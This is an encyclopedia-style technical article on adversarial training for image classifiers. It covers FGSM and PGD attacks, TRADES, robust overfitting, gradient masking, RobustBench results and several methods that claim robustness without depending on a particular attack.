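# Attack-agnostic adversarial training: finding and correcting a model's vulnerabilities during training

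## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Attack-agnostic adversarial training is a family of methods for making machine-learning models harder to fool by finding and correcting their weaknesses during training, without fitting them to one particular attack. The methods grew out of ordinary adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. Most of the research and most of the vocabulary concern image classifiers.

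An adversarial example is an input slightly and deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known one, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a strong classifier at the time, labelled the altered one a gibbon.

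### What the attacker may do

A model's robustness depends on which changes an attacker may make to its inputs and what the attacker knows about it. A threat model specifies both. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can use them to construct adversarial examples. A black-box attacker must rely on the model's outputs, or on examples built against another model that may also fool the target.

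Ideally, adversarial alterations, or perturbations, would be limited to changes a person wouldn't notice. Nobody has a workable definition of that, so researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the threat model allows. The inputs within budget form a "ball" around the original, which for L∞ is a box. The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. The usual L∞ budget there is 8/255, which means each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, may change by up to 8 in either direction.

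A classifier's clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered inputs, and its robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated budget. Any measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it. On RobustBench, the public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

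### A linear classifier by hand

A simple linear classifier can illustrate why such small changes do so much damage. Its weights are (2, −1), and it outputs the positive class whenever its score, 2x₁ − x₂, is above zero. The input (0.3, 0.2) scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so its label is positive.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can change each coordinate by up to ε. The attacker reduces the score most by lowering the first coordinate, whose weight is positive, and raising the second, whose weight is negative, each by ε. The first change reduces the score by 2ε and the second by ε, so the minimum score is 0.4 − 3ε. The label can flip once ε exceeds 0.4/3, or about 0.133. With ε = 0.15, the attacker reaches (0.15, 0.35), which scores −0.05.

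With an L2 budget, the most effective perturbation moves the input in the direction opposite to the weight vector. The vector's length is √5, about 2.24, so the label doesn't change until ε reaches about 0.179. This threshold differs between norms even for the same model and input, so a budget is meaningful only if its norm is specified.

The 3 in 3ε is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this sum grows with the number of inputs. With n weights of average size m, the attacker can shift the score by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an ε of 8/255 can shift a linear score by about 96 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because its effects mostly cancel. On a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, an L∞ perturbation of 0.25 (on pixels running from 0 to 1)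 raised the error to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because their designers make them behave fairly linearly so that they are easy to train.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training picks the weights θ that make the average loss L small on the training inputs x with labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside this objective:

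min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the data. The inner part searches, for each input, for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small. For the linear classifier, the inner search has an exact answer, the 3ε above, so adversarial training amounts to ordinary training with every score made worse by 3ε. Deep networks have no such formula, so a procedure called the inner attack has to search for the perturbation.

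The adversarial training objective is defined over a set of allowed perturbations and does not specify an attack. If the worst-case loss were small on every input, no perturbation in that set could fool the model, whatever algorithm the attacker used. Training depends on a particular attack only through the procedure that approximates the search for the worst perturbation.

### One training step

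The cheapest inner attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. Then move every value by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

For the linear classifier, the gradient's signs are (−1, +1), and FGSM lands on the worst point. It may miss the worst point for a network, because the gradient at x only describes the loss near x, and one large step can overshoot the place where the loss is highest.

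Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. For L∞, Π clips each coordinate to within ε of its starting value. With ε = 0.15 and α = 0.1, the first step in the linear example goes from (0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3), where the score is 0.1. The second step goes to (0.1, 0.4), which is 0.2 from the start in each coordinate, more than ε. Clipping moves it back to (0.15, 0.35), again the worst point in the ball. In training, PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball.

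Finally, the training program updates the weights with one ordinary gradient step, using the perturbed images x′ in place of the originals and keeping the original labels y: θ ← θ − η ∇θ L(θ, x′, y), where η is the learning rate. For the next batch, it searches for new perturbations against the updated model.

Adversarial training holds the perturbations fixed when it updates the weights, and it is not obvious that this is valid, since the perturbations depend on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justified it with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst-case perturbation gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. The theorem requires a smooth function and an exact maximum. A typical network trained with PGD meets neither condition, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

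Adversarial training requires extra computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the usual ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation.

### Why the inner attack matters

Training with FGSM alone is an obvious way to reduce computation. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on random noise of the same size, which left the error between 86% and 91%, so the worst-case direction mattered a great deal. However, they tested the model against the same attack they had used in training.

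Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, their FGSM-trained networks learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces but had no robustness against PGD, a harder test. This failure can be sudden. In *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, with FGSM. After 20 epochs, or passes through the data, it lost almost all its defence against multi-step attacks. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and testing with FGSM alone would not reveal it.

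PGD does much better. To test whether it was finding the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The end points were far apart but had nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that a model robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies only on gradients. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven PGD steps, reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. It was 64.2% against a black-box attack that used seven-step PGD examples built on an independently trained copy of the network.

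The conjecture has held up fairly well on this benchmark. The method's RobustBench entry still has 44.04% accuracy against AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. However, the conjecture applies only to attacks within the same ball and does not cover larger perturbations or other kinds.

### TRADES

Making a model more robust lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) tried to make this trade-off explicit by splitting robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of inputs the model misclassifies without an attack. Boundary error is the share it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across.

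Natural error and robust error can conflict sharply. In one toy example, the inputs lie on a line, and the correct label alternates between intervals of width ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can move every point into an interval with the other label. A classifier that labels every input positive has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because changing the input never changes its output.

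Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

CE(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, on the clean input. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This term penalises the model when its prediction changes between x and x′. The inner attack therefore searches for an x′ where the model's prediction differs from its clean prediction, without using the label.

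The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% but reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and β = 6, Zhang and colleagues reported 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

### Robust overfitting and gradient masking

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) suggest in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that very little of TRADES's improvement over PGD training came from its new loss. They found that long training reduces robustness on new data even while the adversarial loss on the training data keeps falling, an effect they named robust overfitting. With plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end. Stopping at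 the best point matched the 43.4% reported for TRADES, which also came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Any claim that a new method beats PGD training therefore needs a PGD baseline that was stopped at the right time.

Gradient masking is a worse problem because the model was never robust. Its gradients mislead the attack, but the adversarial examples still exist. Suppose a defence rounds pixel values before classifying them. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow and fails, but an attacker who works around the rounding succeeds. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined one leading conference's nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues collected figures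 for four masked defences, which kept between 0% and 9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attacked properly.

### Two loss landscapes

Much of the later work describes a model's weak points in terms of the shape of its loss. The input loss landscape is the loss as a function of changes to the input, with the weights fixed. The weight loss landscape is the loss as a function of changes to the weights, with the data fixed. Either landscape is sharp where a small change raises the loss steeply. An adversarial example is an input close to the original at which the loss is high.

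Adversarial training flattens the loss landscape with respect to the input by design. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) drew attention to the loss landscape with respect to the weights, as a possible explanation for the gap between robustness on training data and on new data. After 200 epochs of PGD training, a small residual network had 84% robust accuracy on its training images and 43% on test images.

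### Where the benchmark stands

These are some of the RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, as of April 2026. The networks differ in size, and the TRADES entry used a very slightly smaller budget.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, Zhang and colleagues | 84.92% | 53.08% |
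| PGD stopped early, Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Top entry, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top entry dates from 2024 and still ranked first in the comparison in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a higher figure, 75.28%, for the most robust model. That model is the same network with an operation added after training, and an attack adapted to that operation lowers the figure to 73.10%.

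Most models score well below this. The 98 robust models that Bunzel took from the leaderboard averaged 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy was about 7.6 points lower than that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design.

The top entry uses a training recipe that was already familiar in 2019, the TRADES loss with ten PGD steps. Bartoldson and colleagues mostly added scale, including 300 million synthetic training images. Their fitted curves level off near 90% robust accuracy, and they estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors. People also reached only about 90% in their small study, because roughly one in ten attacked images no longer looked like its original label. They concluded that getting from 74% to 90% requires more efficient training algorithms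 and better architectures, not just more scale.

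## What it means for training to be attack-agnostic

The RobustBench figures above all concern L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, but real attackers need not stay within that limit. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested a model against a type of attack it had not been trained on. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, against L2 perturbations of up to 1. The network's accuracy was 83.95% under L2 attacks of that size but only 7.67% under L∞ attacks at 8/255.

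They also tried StAdv, which distorts an image by moving its pixels slightly, and ReColor, which shifts its colours. Accuracy against the union of all four attacks was 3.16%. This measure counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, so it can't exceed the accuracy against the most effective single attack.

The same thing happens on CIFAR-10. Each row is a network that Dai and colleagues trained on one attack. The last column covers the union of twelve attacks, with budgets of 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞.

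| Trained on | Clean | L2 | L∞ | StAdv | ReColor | Snow | Union of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 91.1% | 70.0% | 29.4% | 0.8% | 33.7% | 24.6% | 0.1% |
| L∞ | 85.5% | 59.4% | 51.0% | 6.3% | 56.3% | 36.8% | 1.3% |
| StAdv | 87.1% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 56.2% | 5.7% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| Snow | 95.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 92.0% | 0.0% |

Training on L∞ attacks also protects fairly well against L2 attacks. Training on Snow, an attack that adds artificial snow to the image, gives almost no protection against the pixel-level attacks.

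Geometry partly explains this. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the L∞ limit, gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, three and a half times the L2 limit of 0.5. An L2 attacker can change a single colour value by 0.5, sixteen times the L∞ limit. Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, so a model can be robust to one set and have had no training on much of the other.

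### Four claims under one name

"Attack-agnostic" can mean at least four things, and a method may deserve the name in one sense and not in the others.

The weakest claim is that robustness does not depend on the attack algorithm, so the model resists any search procedure within the set of perturbations it trained on. A test of this claim keeps the norm and the budget fixed and changes only the search, using more steps, more restarts or an attack without gradients. A large drop in accuracy refutes the claim. FGSM training fails this test when catastrophic overfitting sets in. PGD training does well. Mądry and colleagues' network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy when AutoAttack replaced PGD. Ordinary PGD training is therefore already close to attack-agnostic in this sense, and a new method needs to offer more.

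Independence from the budget means that the model isn't fitted to one perturbation strength. Every classifier fails if the perturbation is large enough, so a drop in accuracy at larger budgets doesn't by itself show that the method depends on its training budget. A fairer test compares the model with others of the same design, each trained at one of the tested budgets. If a network trained at 12/255 is clearly more accurate at that budget than the supposedly agnostic one, the method depended on its budget. Dai and colleagues treat a larger budget as a new attack, and in some experiments they fine-tune a network from 8/255 to 12/255 just as they would for a new type of attack.

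The table above casts doubt on independence from the type of perturbation. Testing for it requires attacks that the designers used neither in training nor in tuning the method. One type of attack that succeeds is enough to refute the claim, so averages are misleading. For example, the L2-trained network in the table averages 44.25% accuracy over the twelve attacks but has a union accuracy of 0.10%.

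Finally, a method may use no input-space attack at all. Anyone can check this by reading the training code, including the code that chooses settings and decides when to stop. Stopping time matters a great deal because of robust overfitting, and a method with no inner attack still uses PGD if it stops when PGD accuracy peaks. Some methods that perturb only the weights can meet this standard. Latent adversarial training (LAT) can too, although it still runs an attack on hidden activations. Meeting the standard does not show that a model is robust, since ordinary training also uses no input attack and gives no robustness.

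### Continual robust training

Dai and colleagues assume a defender who trains a model on one attack, deploys it and fine-tunes it after learning of each new attack, rather than trying to resist every attack from the start. They accept a higher loss during a grace period after each new attack. The first model therefore needs some robustness to attacks its designers haven't seen, and fine-tuning must not destroy the robustness the model already has.

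Simple fine-tuning on a new attack reduces a model's robustness to earlier ones. An L2-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy against L2 attacks fell from 69.70% to 45.45% after ten epochs of training on StAdv alone. Ten more epochs on L∞ alone cut its accuracy against StAdv from 54.50% to 11.17%.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the adversarial training loss:

λ · average over x of [ max over x′ in C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ ]

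Here h(x) is the vector of logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. C(x) is the set of altered inputs that the known attack allows, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large when the attack can move the logits far from their clean values, whether or not the predicted label changes. This method, adversarial L2 regularisation (ALR), is similar to TRADES but uses the straight-line (L2) distance between logits instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The "L2" in its name refers to that distance, and the penalty works with any type of attack.

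Steadying a model's logits against one attack can help against another because it limits how much the losses under the two attacks can differ. Suppose attack A can move an image's logits by at most 2 from their clean values, and attack B by at most 3. The logits under the two attacks are then at most 5 apart. If the loss changes by at most M for each unit of distance, the two losses differ by at most 5M. Dai and colleagues prove a version of this for averages over a data set, with an allowance for sampling error.

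The bound provides weaker support than it appears to. Training on attack A reduces the 2, but the 3 comes from an attack the trainer hasn't seen, and nothing in the theorem shows that training reduces it. The theorem also limits only the gap between the two losses, which could be small because both are high. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the penalty helps against new types of attack.

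Adding ALR to training often improves accuracy against attacks not used in training. On ImageNette, adding it to L2 training raised L∞ accuracy from 7.67% to 25.22% and union accuracy over the four attacks from 3.16% to 18.01%. L2 accuracy stayed about the same, at 84.41%. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 1, StAdv accuracy rose from 2.08% to 48.23%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.17% to 89.43%.

The StAdv gain warrants some caution. With λ = 0.5, StAdv accuracy was only 17.44%. Dai and colleagues also tested StAdv with a single 20-step gradient attack, so gradient masking could account for part of the improvement. Against L∞ attacks, which they tested with the full AutoAttack suite, the CIFAR-10 gain was much smaller, from 28.41% to 34.00%.

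The choice of the first attack can matter more than the penalty. An ImageNette network trained on L∞ attacks without ALR had a union accuracy of 50.32%, compared with 18.01% for the L2 network with ALR. But its clean accuracy was lower, at 82.52% compared with roughly 90% for the L2 networks. Adding ALR to the L∞ network raised its union accuracy to 52.92%.

Even random noise can improve union accuracy in initial training. Dai and colleagues replaced the worst-case x′ in the penalty with a randomly perturbed input, while still training on L∞ attacks. Union accuracy over the twelve attacks rose from 1.31% to 8.36%, but L∞ accuracy fell from 50.98% to 40.59%. Some of the benefit across attack types therefore seems to come from steadier scores in general rather than from searching for the worst case. During fine-tuning, however, noise usually lowered union accuracy.

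ALR also reduced forgetting. After fine-tuning on StAdv alone, the CIFAR-10 network kept 62.22% accuracy against L2 attacks, compared with 45.45% without the penalty. The version that did best over the whole sequence also revisited old attacks, favoring those that currently caused the most loss. It reached 34.92% union accuracy over the four attacks after 26.86 hours of training. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image reached 37.44% but took 61.09 hours, so the advantage of fine-tuning with ALR is mainly speed. On CIFAR-100, a version of the data set with a hundred classes, ALR generally didn't improve on plain fine-tuning.

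### Training on a chosen mix of attacks

If training on one attack leaves a model vulnerable to others, an obvious response is to train on all of them. *Calibrated Adversarial Sampling* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) starts from an already robust network and fine-tunes it on 21 attacks. Seventeen are "semantic" changes such as fog, blur and snow, one is based on a model of human perception, and the other three use the L∞, L2 and L1 norms. (The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.) Running every attack on every batch would take a lot of computation, so the method picks one attack per training step.

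Training on a badly chosen attack can make a model less robust to others. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an L∞-robust network separately on each of eleven attacks for three epochs and recorded how accuracy changed against all eleven. Training on norm-bounded attacks helped against most semantic ones, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-bounded ones. The changes added up to −1.578, an average loss of about 1.3 percentage points per pair of training and test attacks if accuracy runs from 0 to 1.

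The proposed explanation is that the weights drift too far. A step that reduces the loss on a new attack also reduces the average loss over old and new attacks if the step is short and the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. The more sharply the loss curves, the shorter the step must be. Many epochs on one attack can easily move the weights past this limit, while switching between attacks frequently keeps them from drifting far in any one direction.

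The rule for choosing an attack comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play while still learning what each one pays. Here each attack is a machine, and the payment is an estimate of how much training on that attack improves robustness overall. The estimate has two parts:

- **Effect on the attack itself.** The method fits a line to the logarithm of the attack's recent losses. A steeper fall earns a higher reward.
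- **Effect on other attacks.** When the method returns to some attack k, it compares the loss with the value at k's previous turn. It divides the credit or blame among the attacks used in between, according to how often it used each.

Suppose that between two turns on L∞, the method trains on snow three times and on blur once, and the L∞ loss rises from 1.0 to 1.2. The logarithm of 1.0/1.2 is about −0.18. If all attacks have equal importance, snow's reward falls by 0.14 and blur's by 0.05. This split is crude, because blur may have caused the whole rise in loss, but it requires no extra attacks. The method then balances choosing attacks with high estimated rewards against trying attacks it has used less. This approach comes from the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm, which favours options whose true value might still be high.

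Wang and colleagues report better overall robustness than earlier methods, with high clean accuracy. They call the added attacks "unforeseen" because the network's original training did not include them, but the fine-tuning does. Good results on those 21 attacks show that the method efficiently trains a network against a known list of attacks, but showing that it works regardless of the type of perturbation would require a good result on an attack outside that list.

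### A probability distribution over attackers

A defender who is unsure what the attacker will do can also model that uncertainty directly. *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) replaces the single worst-case attacker with a probability distribution p(x′ | x, θ), called the adversarial channel. This is the probability that the attacker turns a clean input x into x′ when the model has parameters θ. Standard adversarial training is a limiting case in which the channel puts all its probability on the worst perturbation.

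One defence uses the channel during training, while the other leaves training unchanged and uses the channel when an input arrives, to infer what the clean input might have been. Suppose a suspicious picture could have come from either of two originals that were equally common beforehand, and that under the channel the first is three times as likely as the second to have produced it. The originals then get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the combined probability of "cat" is 0.7. This example holds the model's parameters fixed, whereas the exact method also updates the probability distribution over them. The calculation assumes that the attack changes the picture but not its true label.

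How attack-agnostic the training is depends on the channel. Arce and colleagues use "attack-agnostic" for channels such as Gaussian noise that spreads equally in all directions. They also allow channels built from PGD with uncertain settings, mixtures of several attacks, and distributions that a neural network learns. A mixture of PGD and one other attack represents uncertainty about which of the two will come, but gives no weight to a third attack that produces different perturbations. Gaussian noise gives some weight to every perturbation, but very little to the rare directions that do the most damage. Training on a broad range of perturbations therefore doesn't guarantee robustness. In Goodfellow and colleagues' control experiment, training on random noise barely helped against FGSM.

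### Repair at run time

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, correct the network's internal signals, or hidden states, while it processes an input, without changing its trained weights. They assume that clean data produce hidden states near a relatively simple surface within the much larger space of possible states. They train autoencoders, networks that compress a signal and reconstruct it, to recognise this surface at different layers. A state that the autoencoder reconstructs badly is probably off the surface.

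At each layer t, the method adds a correction u to the state x, chosen to keep this total small across the layers:

½‖f(x + u)‖² + (c/2)‖u‖²

The first term measures the distance from the surface after the correction, and the second discourages large corrections. For a one-layer example, suppose the surface is the horizontal axis of a plane and the state is (3, 1), so only the vertical coordinate is wrong. The best correction changes that coordinate by −1/(1 + c). With c = 1, the state ends at (3, 0.5), halfway back to the surface, and with c = 0 it returns to the surface.

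Chen and colleagues call this setting attack-agnostic because the system has access only to clean data and the model. That meets the strict requirement that no input attack be used to build the defence. It doesn't establish robustness to every type of attack, since an alteration that moves a state along the surface leaves the controller nothing to correct. An attacker who knows about the controller can also search for such alterations, so any fair test has to attack the network and the controller together. More fundamentally, the method differs from attack-agnostic adversarial training because it repairs individual signals and leaves the underlying weakness in the weights.

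### Two borderline cases

A method can avoid training on an attack's perturbations and still not be attack-agnostic. For example, it might use PGD only to rank training examples from weakest to strongest, then give the weak ones more influence. PGD still determines which examples training emphasizes, and another attack could change that emphasis.

Which of two inputs is more vulnerable can depend on the norm. Suppose that near input A, the model behaves like the earlier linear classifier, where an L∞ attacker needs a budget of 0.133 and an L2 attacker needs 0.179. A deep network can behave like a different linear classifier near input B. If the score there is 0.32 and the weights are (2, 0), either attacker needs 0.16. A is then the weaker point under L∞, but B is weaker under L2. The method is therefore agnostic about attack type only if its ranking, or at least the robustness of the final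 model, holds when the norm changes. Replacing PGD with a different search in the same ball would test whether the method depends on the algorithm.

The Universal Adversarial Augmenter raises the opposite problem. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train a small network, the generator, to turn an image into a perturbation in one pass. At the start of each epoch they give a classifier new random weights, freeze it, and train the generator to raise the classifier's loss. Because the classifier keeps changing, the generator can't specialise in one network. After ten epochs they freeze the generator and use it to alter the training images for the real model.

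The perturbations are independent of the model being protected but limited to a fixed L∞ budget of 0.03, or about 7.7/255. More importantly, the generator never responds to that model's errors. If the model learns to handle the prepared perturbations but develops another weakness, training won't find it. The Augmenter is a form of data augmentation rather than a method that looks for a model's own vulnerabilities.

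Its reported results are good, but the evidence is weak. On CIFAR-10, the generator alone gave 25.06% accuracy under PGD. Adding two ordinary augmentations, random erasing of image patches and AugMix, raised this to 48.83%, with clean accuracy of 92.29%. The augmentations without the generator reached 33.58%, so the prepared perturbations seem to contribute.

Much of the rest may come from soft labels, which give a little probability to the wrong classes. With another augmentation, RandAugment, soft labels alone raised FGSM accuracy from 6.37% to 43.48%. Such a jump without adversarial training is a reason to suspect gradient masking, and the experiments don't include AutoAttack. It is also odd that the PGD-trained baseline scored 48.95% under FGSM and 68.00% under PGD, since PGD should be the harder test.

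### Why no method can be agnostic about everything

An attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog, and a model that still answered "cat" would be wrong. If robustness meant keeping the original label under every possible change, the model would have to give every input the same label. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, would then be 10%.

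The conflict begins well before the limit on perturbation size, ε, disappears. Suppose two images with different true labels are no more than 2ε apart. The point halfway between them is within ε of both. The model can give that point only one label, so an attacker can use it to cause an error on at least one of the two images, however the model was trained. Even the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 seems large enough to cause some conflict, judging by Bartoldson and colleagues' small study with people.

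Training could instead aim for robustness to every change that preserves the true label. That is the right goal in principle, but it requires knowing the true label of every altered image, which is the problem the classifier was supposed to solve. Lists of permitted changes only partly get around this. Slightly bending an image or shifting its colours may preserve its label, but doing both and adding snow may not. The union tests above apply one attack at a time, so they miss such combinations. Someone still has to decide how much combined change to allow, and a method can be agnostic only within that limit.

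## Finding and correcting weak training examples and classes

Standard adversarial training gives every training image the same budget and the same weight in the loss. Some images are much easier to attack than others, so several methods score each image's vulnerability and adjust its training accordingly. These methods differ in whether they train harder on the weak images or the strong ones.

### Scoring an example by its margin

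*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) measures an example's vulnerability by its margin, the distance to the decision boundary. If the margin is small, a small perturbation can push the example across the boundary. The budgets at which the earlier linear classifier's label could flip were such margins, one for each norm.

No simple formula gives this distance for a deep network. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, estimate it from the model's output probabilities. They take the probability of the correct class y and subtract the highest probability among the wrong classes:

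d(x, y) = p_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x)

For example, a model might give these probabilities for three pictures of cats:

| Picture | Cat | Dog | Truck | Score margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.30 |

C is the most vulnerable, since the model already misclassifies it. B comes next because "dog" is a close second, and A is the safest. The calculation uses no attack and takes little more computation than running the model once on the clean picture.

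However, the gap between probabilities doesn't measure how far an example is from the decision boundary. If an attacker can reduce A's score margin by 10 per unit of perturbation but B's by only 0.5, A reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.05 and B at 0.1. A is therefore easier to attack, despite its much larger score margin.

### Larger budgets for strong examples

Fakorede and colleagues use the score margin to give each training example its own perturbation budget:

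εᵢ = ε · exp(α · dᵢ)

Here ε is the usual 8/255, and α controls how widely the budgets vary. With α = 0.58, the paper's setting for PGD training on CIFAR-10, picture A, the strongest example, gets the largest budget, about 10.7/255, while B gets 8.2/255 and C gets 6.7/255.

The reason is the shape of the cross-entropy loss. Suppose an attack on a two-class model lowers the correct class's logit by 1 relative to the other. The loss rises by 0.62 if the example starts on the decision boundary, but by only 0.08 if the correct class starts 3 ahead. With a uniform budget, the inner attack therefore adds little loss on strong examples, and a larger budget gives training more loss to reduce.

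Fakorede and colleagues state as a theorem that, when two examples are attacked within the same budget, the loss increases more for the one with the higher clean loss. This holds if the model is about equally steep around both examples, which isn't guaranteed for a deep network. Pictures A and B are a counterexample because a perturbation of 0.1 moves A well past the boundary but B only up to it.

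They also tried a second score, which measures how far the class probabilities spread around the correct one. Picture C scores 0.21 and picture B 0.18, so it wrongly ranks the misclassified picture as the safer of the two. The score still worked about as well as the margin in their experiments, which suggests that the exact ranking isn't critical.

Training ran for 80 epochs at a budget of 4/255, then for 30 more with individual budgets. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network than ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.92% with standard PGD training to 54.16%, and clean accuracy rose from 86.21% to 86.82%. With a ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 47.95% to 49.96% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.94% to 49.73% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, it rose from 17.91% to 19.75%.

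The gains also held under two black-box attacks, which makes gradient masking a less likely explanation. However, some of the improvement may come from using a smaller budget in the first 80 epochs, since standard PGD training uses the full budget throughout.

### Extra smoothing for weak examples

Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, argue for the opposite approach. They define an example's vulnerability as the increase in loss that an attack causes:

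AV = L(x + δ) − L(x)

In ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10, this vulnerability became more uneven over time. The weakest tenth of the training images became more vulnerable, while the average vulnerability of the strongest tenth fell below zero, meaning the attack lowered their loss on average.

The training objective permits this because it depends only on the average across examples. Suppose an attack raises the loss on each of two images by 0.5. If the model changes so that the increases are 0.1 and 0.8, the average increase falls to 0.45, even though the increase for one image is now much larger. Li and Spratling call this the robust shortcut.

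They then measured how far they could push each training image in the direction that 50-step PGD had found before the prediction changed. For about 20% of the images, it changed within the training budget, and for about 5%, within a third of it. About half the images kept their original prediction at twice the budget, and about 14% kept it at the largest push tried, which was more than 30 times the budget. By then many of these images were unrecognisable to a person, but the model still gave them the original label with high confidence.

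A good classifier should change its answer when the object disappears, so keeping the same answer is hardly a success. Li and Spratling call this disordered robustness. It also applies to only one direction for each image, so a much smaller perturbation in another direction might still fool the model.

One study tested whether uneven vulnerability harms robustness on new data by fine-tuning a PGD-trained PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18, with an extra penalty on the most vulnerable tenth of each batch. Test accuracy under 50-step PGD was 55.95%, compared with 51.78% for the standard method. Vulnerability also varied less across the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.196 rather than 0.467.

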